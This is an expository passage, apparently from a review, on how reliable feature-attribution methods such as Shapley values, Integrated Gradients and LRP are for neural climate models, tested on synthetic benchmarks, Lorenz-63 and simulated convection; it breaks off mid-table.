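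Real predictors are rarely identical, but strongly correlated predictors are nearly as bad. Let x₁ have a standard deviation of 1°C, and let x₂ be x₁ plus independent noise of 0.1°C, so that their correlation is 0.995. If chance weather adds an unpredictable 0.5°C to the outcome, a network that uses only x₁ has a typical error of 0.50°C, and a network that uses only x₂ has a typical error of 0.51°C. A record of 150 independent examples would determine a only to within about ±0.8. The El Niño network has this problem in both space and time, because its inputs include heat content at neighbouring points and in three consecutive months. Experiments on artificial data have measured the effect of such correlation on the maps.

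In the example, the attributions sum to 2 and raising both inputs by 1 raises the forecast by 1, whatever the value of a. The total attribution over a group of correlated grid points is therefore safer to interpret than the attribution at any one of them, as long as the group includes all the inputs that vary together.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a related theorem about rankings. When inputs are correlated, no ranking can agree with each model's own attributions, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order. This is because two equally good models can rank the same pair in opposite orders, so a fixed ranking must contradict one of them. Averaging the attributions of many retrained models gives a stable result, but inputs with interchangeable roles tie. In the example above, the average would be about (1, 1), which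 might not match any network in the collection, including the one that makes the forecasts.

### Inputs that never occur

Shapley values and occlusion replace some inputs while keeping others. When inputs are correlated, this creates combinations that do not occur in reality. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the calculation can pair "never married" with "husband". An oceanic equivalent would be one grid point at El Niño temperatures surrounded by points at La Niña temperatures. Researchers call such inputs off-manifold because they lie outside the data manifold, the thin region of all possible inputs that contains real data.

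A network returns a number for these inputs too, but its training gave it no reason to return a sensible one. Consider

f = x₁ + c·x₁·(x₁ − x₂)

If the inputs are always equal in reality, the second term is always zero and c has no effect on any real forecast. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1 + c/2 and −c/2. They are (1, 0) when c is 0 and (3, −2) when c is 4. The difference comes entirely from the output at the impossible input (1, 0), which is 1 when c is 0 and 5 when c is 4.

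*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an experiment on a model that originally ignored its second input. Changing the model only in regions away from the data left its test error at zero, but the Shapley values then ranked the second input above the first for more than half of the data points. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result. When the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂ and the model is constant within each cell of a grid, the usual kind of SHAP explanation gives a user no information about the model's other predictions on that line.

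Path methods can also evaluate the network on inputs unlike any in the real data. If x₂ always equals x₁² in nature, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), although a real input with x₁ = 0.5 would have x₂ = 0.25. If an El Niño network takes anomalies as inputs and the baseline is a normal ocean, the intermediate states are weaker versions of the present anomalies, and these are fairly plausible. If the inputs are raw temperatures and the baseline is 0°C, the halfway state is unrealistic, with the tropical ocean at about 14°C.

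The problem remains even when the path stays within the data. For the function with c, the straight path stays on the line x₁ = x₂, yet Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as Shapley values, 1 + c/2 and −c/2. This is because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one input alone, which moves the point off the line.

One remedy is to fill in the missing inputs only with values compatible with the known ones, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If x₁ is 1, then x₂ must be 1 too. When the data average zero, this gives Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2) for every value of c, so the network's behaviour at impossible inputs no longer affects them. However, x₂ gets half the credit even when c is zero and the network ignores it. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two definitions of a missing input agree only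 when the inputs are independent. The remedy is also hard to apply to maps, because it requires an estimate of how thousands of grid points depend on one another. Frye and colleagues either used a generative model of the data or trained a second model to predict the required averages directly.

### What training on forecast error leaves open

Training usually penalizes errors in the forecasts but does not directly penalize errors in their derivatives. A function's slope can change a lot while its values barely change. Adding 0.01·sin(100x) to a forecast alters it by at most 0.01°C but alters the gradient by up to 1. If the true sensitivity is 0.3, the network's gradient could then be anything from −0.7 to 1.3.

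Günther and colleagues proved that if a model may contain arbitrary small wiggles of this sort, its gradient at one point carries no information about its predictions elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative once its size and rate of change are both limited. SmoothGrad reduces the effect of wiggles, and with noise of 0.1 it would average this one away almost entirely.

Observations alone do not constrain a linear network's derivatives in directions in which the data never vary. The El Niño record has fewer than 150 observed examples for each calendar month, so their anomalies span fewer than 150 independent directions in a 10,368-dimensional space. In all the other directions, the network's design, its starting weights and any penalty on large weights determine the derivatives. Pretraining on climate simulations, as Ham and colleagues did, adds many more examples, but the derivatives then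 partly reflect the physics of the simulations.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that an image classifier can generalize well to new data even if its gradients don't line up with the directions in which real images vary. Training on deliberately perturbed images improved the alignment on every dataset they tried. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to the score of every class changes a classifier's gradients but not its predictions. This doesn't apply to forecasts of a single number, such as the Niño 3.4 index, because adding a function would change the forecast.

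Autoregressive rollouts constrain derivatives somewhat more. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) splits the error after each step into two parts:

new total error = error made in this step + J × error carried over

When a network's forecast is fed back in as its next input, the error after each step is the new error from that step plus, approximately, the previous error multiplied by the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Training on single steps controls only the new error. Suppose each step of a one-variable model adds an error of 0.01. After ten steps the total error is 0.10 if J is 1, but 1.13 if J is 1.5. Two networks with the same one-step score can therefore have errors that differ elevenfold after ten steps.

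*When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) describes an emulator of a chaotic system that had a one-step error of 0.4% but lost its skill within four steps. A skilful long rollout is therefore some evidence that the network's derivatives are reasonable, at least in the directions in which errors grow. Errors in a chaotic system also grow under the true equations, so rapid error growth does not prove that the network is bad.

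### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, asked how much a person can infer about a network's behaviour from an attribution. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

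Two models can give an input the same attribution but respond in opposite directions to a small change in it. Suppose model A is f = x, and model B rises by 3 per unit until x = 0.5 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method with a baseline of 0 assigns x an attribution of 1 in both models. Near x = 1, however, a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Any rule that infers the direction of the change from the attribution alone is therefore wrong for one of the models. The same construction works whenever the function can bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood of interest. Linearity extends it to models with many inputs, because one input's function can bend while the rest stay the same.

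In the worst case, no rule based on such attributions alone does better than random guessing at describing how a model responds near a given input, detecting whether it relies on a spurious input, or finding a change that would alter its output.

Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem. Caraker and colleagues cite it as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both. The attribution of 1 also correctly accounts for both models' rise from the baseline. But the theorem shows that a user cannot infer from this attribution what the model would do if the input changed, unless they know something more about the model.

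Attributions still convert exactly into sensitivities if the network is known to be linear, and gradients still describe the response to small changes. A researcher can also change the input and run the network again. For example, at x = 1.01, model A gives 1.01 and model B gives 0.99, which distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the user has defined the question precisely, such repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods. For an ocean forecast, the altered inputs must still be realistic.

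### Attribution and causation

Even a perfect description of the network leaves open what would happen in the ocean. Suppose that a burst of westerly wind has two effects. It cools a patch of the western Pacific by 0.5°C through evaporation, and it pushes warm water east, which raises the Niño 3.4 index by 0.4°C a few months later. Suppose also that the cool patch itself has no influence on the index. A network that receives the patch temperature but not the wind will learn

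forecast = −0.8 × patch anomaly

When the patch is 0.5°C colder than normal, the network forecasts a rise of 0.4°C in the index, and the attribution method assigns all of it to the patch. That attribution is faithful, and the forecast is accurate because the wind causes both the cooling and the later warming. But if someone cooled the patch by 0.5°C without changing the wind, the network would still predict a rise of 0.4°C, while the actual index would not change. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

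An input can receive a large attribution even without any statistical relationship to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the quantity to predict and x₂ is unrelated to it. The best forecast is x₁ + x₂, because adding x₂ cancels the disturbance in x₁. If y is 2 and x₂ is 3, then x₁ is −1, and with a baseline of zero the attributions are −1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting y.

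Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A model that diagnoses a disease from blood pressure may need the patient's age to correct for the normal rise in pressure with age, even if the disease is equally common at all ages. In an ocean forecast, a distant patch could likewise help the network subtract local noise from a more informative region. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, so a scientist who searches the resulting maps for new precursors may find corrections for noise instead. In the example, the network's sensitivity to x₂ is 1, but a real increase in x₂ would leave even the forecast unchanged, because x₁ would fall by the same amount.

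## Tests on artificial data with known answers

The correct attribution for a real El Niño forecast is unknown, so researchers can test attribution methods on an invented system whose rules they know. They train a network to predict the system, then check whether the methods recover those rules.

### A sum of separate functions

The simplest way to get a known answer is to give each grid point its own function and add up the results:

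F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

If each function is zero when its input is zero, Cᵢ(xᵢ) is exactly the contribution of point i relative to a baseline of zero. For example, suppose point A adds 0.3 to the output for each degree above normal and subtracts 0.1 for each degree below, while point B subtracts 0.2 for each degree above normal and adds 0.2 for each degree below. If A is 1°C warm and B is 2°C cold, A contributes 0.3 and B contributes 0.4. Changing B has no effect on A's contribution, so no part of the output has to be divided between them.

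Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion gave three different attributions for x₁·x₂² because its two inputs interact. When a function is a sum of separate terms Cᵢ(xᵢ), one for each input, all three methods give each input the value of its own term. Input times gradient can still be wrong where Cᵢ is nonlinear.

### The first climate benchmark

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, used such a sum to build the first nonlinear benchmark of this kind for geoscience. They generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea surface temperature anomalies, each with 458 ocean points on a 10-degree grid. They drew the maps at random from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many variables at once. The correlations between points came from real observations, so the maps had realistic warm and cold patches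 and links between distant regions.

Each point's function consisted of straight segments joined at five bends. The researchers chose the slopes at random but made neighbouring points respond similarly. The output was an invented regional climate variable whose highest values tended to occur with La Niña-like maps and whose lowest tended to occur with El Niño-like ones.

They trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the other 100,000. The network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output, while a linear regression explained 65%. This high accuracy was essential because the attribution methods explain the network, so their results can be compared with the known contributions in the function F only if the network closely approximates F.

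The researchers then correlated each explanation with the map of true contributions. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion of single grid points and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It averaged almost zero for plain gradients and SmoothGrad. In one example, the true contributions were positive over the eastern tropical and southern Pacific and negative over the tropical Atlantic, but the gradient had the opposite sign in each region.

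The gradients may still have been correct despite that result, because the published comparison scored them only against the contributions. Even if a point's gradient is constant, its contribution changes sign between warm and cold anomalies. These are equally common in the data, so gradients and contributions are largely unrelated across a map, and even a perfect map of the slopes of F would have scored close to zero. A gradient map should be compared with those slopes, which the benchmark also supplies.

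The score of 0.8 depends on the model as well as the attribution method. Integrated Gradients and occlusion would score 1 on F itself, apart from small numerical errors, so they scored below 1 because the network had learned something slightly different from F. The effect is stronger for the linear regression. Input times gradient gives the exact contributions in a linear model, yet the regression's maps had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth.

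### Circles and squares

Fully connected networks treat each grid point as a separate input, whereas convolutional networks detect local shapes. Mamalakis and colleagues designed their fidelity study for convolutional networks, using images of 65 by 65 pixels that contained circular and square frames. The network classified each image by which kind of frame covered more pixels. Relative to a blank image, each pixel of a square frame contributes +1 to the answer "squares", each pixel of a circular frame contributes −1, and the background contributes zero. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified just over 99% of the test images correctly.

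The table compares the results with those of the first benchmark. The scores for the second task come from a few example images, though the researchers report a similar ranking over many images.

| Method | Temperature maps | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.58 in one example, ignoring sign | 0.1–0.2 |
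| LRP, basic and alpha-1-beta-0 combined | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same combination with a flat lowest layer | Not tested | About 0.7 |
| Deep SHAP | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |

The best methods on the temperature maps were only middling here, so a ranking from one benchmark does not carry over to another network and task. The true answer is also less clear-cut than in the first benchmark, because a pixel's value of +1 or −1 depends on the shape it forms with the pixels around it. The total for a whole frame is well defined, but dividing it equally among the frame's pixels is a convention.

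In a shallow network, gradients at nearby inputs are similar. As networks get deeper, these gradients become less similar, until a gradient map looks like random noise. This effect is called gradient shattering. Mamalakis and colleagues blamed it for some of the speckle in their maps, although their network had fewer than ten layers. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients have the same speckle because they are calculated from gradients.

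SmoothGrad did not solve the problem. In one example where squares covered more area, the plain gradient was mostly positive on the squares and negative on the circle, as it should be, but SmoothGrad was mostly negative. The noise may have been too strong. Smilkov and colleagues had recommended a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range, but here it was 1, the whole difference between a frame pixel and the background, so many of the noisy images probably contained no recognizable frames.

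Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found a related weakness in a test of robustness, which measures how much an explanation can change after a tiny change in the input. They built one network by hand to compute a function with abrupt changes in slope, and trained other networks to imitate it. The score for input times gradient was 1.9 on the handmade network and 97 on the trained ones. For Integrated Gradients it rose from 1.9 to 18, and for sampled Shapley values only from 0.8 to 1.0. The trained networks made almost the same predictions as the handmade one, so the instability came from how they computed the function and not from the function itself.

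The alpha-1-beta-0 rule produces maps with only one sign, so they cannot distinguish the parts of an image that support an answer from those that count against it. Mamalakis and colleagues tested the rule on an image with two squares and one circle. It marked all three frames as positive, although the circle counted against the answer. When they used the rule to explain the rejected answer for another image, it marked every frame as negative.

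The rule also mixed positive and negative contributions in the temperature benchmark. In one case, it highlighted the Atlantic as a positive influence when the Atlantic actually lowered the output. For a linear model, the rule highlighted only the places that contributed positively, so the mixing seems to depend on the model's complexity. Combining the two LRP rules worked best on the circles and squares because the basic rule in the upper layers kept the signs apart and alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers kept the map smooth.

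**Blindness to zero inputs.** For the third problem, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1. They then adjusted the constant terms in the network's first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. For example, a neuron with a weight of 2, an input of 1 and no constant term has a value of 2. After the shift, its input is 0, and a constant term of 2 keeps its value at 2. But the input-times-gradient attribution changes from 1 × 2 = 2 to 0 × 2 = 0.

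Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and most LRP rules gave no attribution to the bodies of the frames in the shifted images, and most of these methods highlighted only the outlines. Deep SHAP and the LRP combination with a flat lowest layer gave similar maps before and after the shift. The failures were much the same with a new network trained on the shifted images, so the adjusted constant terms did not cause them.

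A change of units from kelvin to degrees Celsius shifts climate data in the same way. Shifting the baseline along with the data corrects the problem for Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of −1 everywhere, the path would pass through the same states of the network as before and produce exactly the original map. Input times gradient has no adjustable baseline. Lee and colleagues ran a test where an input of zero carried real information, as a heart rate of zero would. On the handmade network, input times gradient had a mean squared error of 11.9, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values had no error.

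### From frames to atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis and colleagues also tried the methods on a more realistic task. They used 456 days of climate model output on which experts had marked atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. They cut each day's map into six segments and trained a network to predict whether a segment contained no atmospheric rivers, one, or at least two. Its inputs were the east-west wind, the north-south wind and the total water vapour. The network was almost twice as deep as the one for circles and squares and was right 62% of the time.

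Gradient shattering was much worse here. For a segment with two atmospheric rivers, the maps from gradients, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and the basic LRP rule were too noisy to interpret. Deep SHAP and the combined LRP rule highlighted wind patterns near both rivers.

This confirms that the noise occurs with climate data, but it does not show that the clearer maps were faithful. The researchers point out that the experts' markings cannot replace a true attribution, because a network can use information outside the rivers. They recommend applying several methods and interpreting the maps with each method's weaknesses in mind. But agreement between methods is weak evidence that their maps are faithful when the methods are nearly the same calculation. In both studies' networks, for example, the basic LRP rule was equivalent to input times gradient.

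### Correlated grid points

When inputs are correlated, equally skilful networks can rely on different ones. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured the effect by extending the temperature benchmark. They began with the observed correlations between 460 ocean points and strengthened them in nine steps:

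new correlation = (1 − w) × old correlation + w

The weight w rose from 0.1 in the first step to 0.9 in the last. By this formula, two points that were uncorrelated at the start would have a correlation of 0.10 in the first dataset, 0.85 in the fifth, 0.94 in the sixth and more than 0.999 in the ninth. Neighbouring points in a real ocean can be that similar, but distant ones are not, so points in the last datasets are far more correlated than they would be in nature.

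For each dataset, they trained ten networks at each of four sample sizes: 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 artificial maps. The ten networks differed only in their random starting weights, and there were 360 networks in all. They explained the networks with input times gradient and Kernel SHAP, and used plain gradients as a check. Kernel SHAP needed 10,000 runs of the network per map before its results stopped changing between attempts.

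Stronger correlation made agreement with the true contributions more variable but did not lower it on average. With 1,000 training maps, the average rose at first, probably because smoother maps made the task easier to learn. In the first dataset the scores clustered around their average, but from the sixth dataset on they varied widely, and some explanations matched the truth very poorly. The maps of the ten networks also differed more from each other. The attributions were spread over more grid points, which made them harder to interpret.

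With a million training maps, the networks learned nearly the right function, and their explanations closely matched the true ones at every strength of correlation. This result offers little reassurance for El Niño research, because the observed record is far shorter.

The widening may have occurred because the methods became less faithful or because the networks learned different functions. To tell which, Krell and colleagues set 50 random grid points to zero and checked whether the change in the network's output matched the sum of those points' attributions. They did this 30 times for each map. The scores hardly depended on the strength of correlation, which suggests that the methods were still faithful and the networks had learned different functions. The check is imperfect because, when neighbouring points are nearly identical, a map with scattered zeros is unlike the data the network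 was trained on.

The study also suggests a test that doesn't require a known answer. When the ten networks had similar explanations for a sample, those explanations were usually close to the truth. A researcher can therefore retrain a network several times and distrust maps that change between runs. Stable maps can still be wrong, for example if a penalty on large weights makes every network split the credit between two identical inputs when only one of them drives the output.

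### Grouping grid points

If networks differ mainly in which of several neighbouring points they use, explanations of whole blocks should agree better than explanations of single points. Krell and colleagues tested this with blocks from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 points. Even explanations of 2-by-2 blocks agreed substantially better with the true contributions than explanations of single points did, which means that much of the disagreement was between close neighbours.

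They calculated SHAP values for the blocks both by treating each block as a single input and by running SHAP on single points and adding up the results. The two methods gave almost identical values. Krell and colleagues took this as further evidence that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate. But in a sum of separate functions, the Shapley value of a block always equals the sum of the values of its points, so a network that has learned such a sum will give matching results whether or not its inputs are correlated.

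Networks that combine neighbouring points in more complex ways may behave differently. Krell and colleagues cite their earlier work on FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog, where the explanations depended heavily on how they grouped the inputs. Different groupings could give opposite descriptions of the network's behaviour.

Grouping also loses detail. On this grid, a 2-by-2 block covers about 20 degrees of latitude and 22 of longitude, which is twice the height of the Niño 3.4 region and nearly half its width. Positive and negative contributions within a block cancel.

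### Whose answer is the true one?

These tests compare an explanation of a network with the rules used to generate the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about how the data arose from the truth about what the trained model does. Faithfulness concerns only the model. *xaitimesynth* (2026), which introduces software for building such benchmarks from time series, also notes that the known answer may not match what the model learned.

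Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, Integrated Gradients placed 95% of the attribution on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 53%, most likely because the networks had learned to use the background as a clue. If so, a benchmark that counted only the shape as correct would have penalized the method for accurately showing that the networks used the background.

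One solution is to build the network by hand so that it computes exactly the intended function, as Lee and colleagues did. But handmade networks can behave differently from trained ones, as the robustness test showed.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues change the input to a trained network and use its response as the true answer. In one version, they remove a part such as a wing from an artificial image of a bird and record how much the output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble what the network was trained on. The method works even for a poor model, because it measures only how the model responds.

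However, this ground truth is itself a form of occlusion, so it favours methods that define importance in the same way. In the version for tables of numbers, the researchers lower one input by a hundredth of its range and record the change in output. For such a small step, this change is close to the gradient divided by 100. The "true" importance is therefore a sensitivity, and a correct attribution could score badly against it.

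Interactions between inputs raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an input x has a weight of 1 when a switch is at 0 and a weight of 3 when the switch is at 1. With x = 1 and the switch at 1, the output is 3. It would be reasonable to credit all 3 to x. Shapley values credit 2 to x and 1 to the switch, because x adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which averages to 2. Lee and colleagues tested functions of this kind. On the handmade network, Integrated Gradients had no error and sampled Shapley values had a mean squared error of 0.07. On simple weighted sums, both were almost perfect. The difference probably comes more from how the benchmark divides credit than from mistakes in computing the Shapley values.

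A sum of separate functions avoids this problem because it has no interactions, but that also makes it an easy test. It can reveal defects that users need to know about, such as the mixed signs of alpha-1-beta-0. It doesn't show whether a method can handle interactions like the Bjerknes feedback, in which the effect of a wind anomaly depends on the state of the ocean beneath it. Testing that requires systems with interacting dynamics, where the correct sensitivities can be calculated from known equations.

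## Tests on physical systems with known equations

Two studies from 2026 checked networks' explanations against sensitivities calculated from governing equations. One used a system with three interacting variables, and the other used a simulated fluid.

### Lorenz's three equations

In 1963 Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of convection, now called Lorenz-63. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

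dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The products xz and xy are the interactions. The state never settles down or repeats itself. It traces out a shape with two lobes, like a butterfly's wings, circling one lobe for a while before crossing to the other. Two almost identical states in the corridor between the lobes can end up on different sides, which made the model the standard example of chaos.

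Higgs and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. The training and test data came from different parts of one long simulation. On the test data, the network explained 99.99% of the variance (R² = 0.9999). The researchers then computed explanations for states from a separate simulation.

### References built from the tangent-linear model

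Suppose that the starting state changes by small amounts δx, δy and δz. Differentiating Lorenz's equations shows how these changes evolve:

d(δx)/dt = σ(δy − δx)

d(δy)/dt = (ρ − z)δx − δy − xδz

d(δz)/dt = yδx + xδy − βδz

This is the tangent-linear model. Solving it along a trajectory for 0.25 time units gives nine numbers, the sensitivity of each of the three forecast variables to each of the three starting values. The calculation doesn't use the network. Because the equations fully define this system, the sensitivities are exact apart from small numerical errors.

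Higgs and colleagues replaced the network's gradients with these physical derivatives in the formulas of the explanation methods. This gave them one reference for each family of methods.

| Reference | Calculation | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | Physical derivative | Saliency |
| State-weighted | Input × physical derivative | Input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) |
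| Path-integrated | Change from baseline × average physical derivative along the straight path | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

The references can differ on which variable matters most. At the state (x, y, z) = (1, 1, 20), the rate of change of y has sensitivities of 8, −1 and −1 to x, y and z, so x has the strongest influence. Multiplying each sensitivity by the value of its variable gives 8, −1 and −20, which makes z the strongest.

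Meteorologists have long used the tangent-linear sensitivities, but the other two references are new. The match with Shapley values is looser than the others because Shapley values average over orderings of the inputs rather than along a path.

### How closely the explanations matched

The researchers tested seven methods at 500 states: saliency, input times gradient, three LRP rules, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, which require only eight input combinations when there are three inputs. They used four measures to compare the explanations with reference values. The correlation between the magnitudes of the two sets of values, pooled over all states, best distinguished matching references from others. It was 0.86 to 0.99 for a method's matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 for a reference meant for another family of methods.

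As in the artificial temperature benchmark, even a perfect saliency map would score poorly against a reference for contributions, so the low figures do not mean that the methods failed.

The range of 0.86 to 0.99 leaves out the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, whose explanations had a correlation of only 0.68 with those of its reference, input times gradient. The epsilon and gamma rules reached 0.95. The correlation was lower even though Higgs and colleagues used alpha-1-beta-0 in just one layer and the epsilon rule in the others. Alpha-1-beta-0 discards negative contributions, and in Lorenz's equations opposing terms largely determine what happens next.

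Agreement on the direction of influence distinguished less clearly between matching and mismatched references. Methods had the same sign as their matching reference in 90 to 100% of cases and the same sign as a mismatched one in 65 to 76%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Higgs and colleagues attribute the agreement with mismatched references to the Lorenz equations fixing the signs for all three references. That can be only part of the reason, because multiplying a sensitivity by a negative input reverses its sign.

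A high score requires the network to have learned the right response and the method to describe the network correctly. Saliency always meets the second condition because the software computes the network's gradient exactly, so any gap between saliency and the tangent-linear reference is an error in what the network learned. Integrated Gradients also tests the network on unfamiliar inputs, because the path from the mean state crosses states that the system never visits. Lorenz's equations still give correct derivatives at those states, but the network had no training data there. The method's good score suggests that this had a limited effect here, though a system with three variables allows few kinds of unfamiliar input.

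### Why agreement was worst where forecasts were best

The largest sensitivities occur in the corridor between the lobes and dominate the pooled correlations, which hides large differences between states. Higgs and colleagues therefore also compared explanations with their references one state at a time.

They related the disagreement to how unevenly the system stretches small changes. A tiny ball of starting states becomes an ellipsoid after 0.25 time units, and the ratio of its longest axis to its shortest measures the unevenness. The ratio is high in the corridor and low in the lobes. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecast error rose with the ratio. So the explanations were more physically accurate in the corridor, where forecasts were harder, than in the lobes.

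The reason is that errors grow much faster near the fixed point x = y = z = 0, which trajectories pass near when they cross between lobes, than at the centre of a lobe. Calculated from the equations, the fastest-growing error at the fixed point becomes about 19 times larger in 0.25 time units, while growing errors at the centre of a lobe increase by only about 2%. If two training states near the fixed point start 0.1 apart in the growing direction, they end up about 1.9 apart, and a network with half the correct response would get that separation wrong by nearly 1. At the centre of a lobe, the same mistake would produce an error of only about 0.05. Training on forecast error therefore corrects wrong sensitivities near the fixed point but does little to correct them in the lobes.

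Part of the pattern may come from the scoring, because the researchers measured disagreement by the angle between the true sensitivities and the network's, which depends on relative errors. If the true sensitivities are (5, 0.5) and the network has (5.2, 0.3), the cosine of the angle is 0.999. If they are (0.3, 0.2) and the network has (0.5, 0), the errors are just as large but the cosine is 0.83. The link to forecast error is also weak. Its rank correlation with the ratio was only 0.23, so many individual states must be exceptions to the pattern that the best forecasts have the worst explanations.

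Other work on the same equations supports the idea that networks learn stretching better than squeezing. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on Lorenz-63 and computed their Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small errors grow or shrink. The true values are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. Networks with small test errors reproduced the growth rate reasonably well but were far off on the shrinking rate. For a fully connected network, the combined error in the three exponents was 9.7. When the training also penalized errors in the derivatives, that error fell to 0.01.

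The system's states lie on nearly flat sheets, so the training data hardly vary in the direction in which nearby states converge. This probably explains some of the error, but Park and colleagues also tried training data from outside the usual states, and the network's long-run statistics were still wrong.

The networks' derivatives can still be accurate. Wang, Chen and Thuerey (2026), in *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity*, trained small networks to advance the Lorenz-63 system by 0.01 time units and averaged the derivatives of five of them. At the origin, one extra unit of x raises y by 0.2663 one step later, and the networks' average was 0.2657. The match was nearly as good at the centres of the lobes and at one other state.

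That test was easier in some respects. The state hardly changes over such a short step, so even a forecast of no change would have derivatives with a cosine similarity of about 0.985 to the true ones at the origin. The training data also covered the system well, with 80,000 states from 100 starting points. When Wang and colleagues trained only on trajectories from one lobe, the errors in the derivatives grew toward the other lobe. Adding 10% noise to the training data hardly affected the strongest growth factor at the origin (1.124 instead of 1.126), but it changed the shrinking factor at the centre of a lobe from 0.87 to about 0.62.

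Higgs and colleagues describe Lorenz-63 as a best case for testing explanations. The network receives the complete state of the system, the exact derivatives are available, and a plot can show every state. The system also has no neighbouring grid points that a network could use interchangeably.

### Convection between two plates

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, made a similar comparison for Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a layer of fluid lies between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Warm plumes rise, cold ones sink, and the fluid forms rolls. The researchers simulated this flow in two dimensions on a grid of 128 by 64 points. Each point has a temperature and two velocity components, so the state has 24,576 numbers.

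Every simulation began with the fluid at rest and a small random disturbance in temperature. The researchers used 50 simulations for training and 20 for testing, and they trained four networks to predict the state 0.1 time units ahead:

- The Fourier Neural Operator (FNO) breaks each field into waves of different lengths and learns how to change them.
- The Adaptive Fourier Neural Operator (AFNO) also works on waves, with a more economical way of mixing them.
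- The Swin Transformer compares points within small windows, then shifts the windows so that information can spread across the grid.
- IFactFormer-RB compares points along one axis of the grid at a time and refines the result by repeated small corrections.

All four had the same data, error measure, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. None saw any derivatives during training.

In the convection experiment, the adjoint came from the same simulation software as the data, so it shared the equations, grid and starting states. Chen and colleagues therefore call it "matched". Any disagreement between the network and this adjoint has to come from the network. When researchers compare a weather network with the adjoint of a separate weather model, the two may disagree because the models have different resolutions or represent different processes.

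The quantity to explain was the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead. The adjoint and each network's gradients gave the sensitivity of this average to the temperature and velocity at every grid point, in the starting state and each stored state in between.

### Similar forecasts, different sensitivities

All four networks forecast the flow well, with average errors below about 12% of the size of the true fields after 100 steps. IFactFormer-RB was the most accurate, with errors below 6%, followed by the Swin Transformer, AFNO and FNO.

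Chen and colleagues compared the sensitivities with the adjoint using cosine similarity and relative error. Cosine similarity measures whether two maps have the same pattern, regardless of their strength. It is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Relative error also counts differences in strength, and would be 1 for a map of all zeros.

| Network | Forecast rank | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error |
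|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.8 | About 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 0.3 | Close to 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | About 0.5 | About 1.4 |
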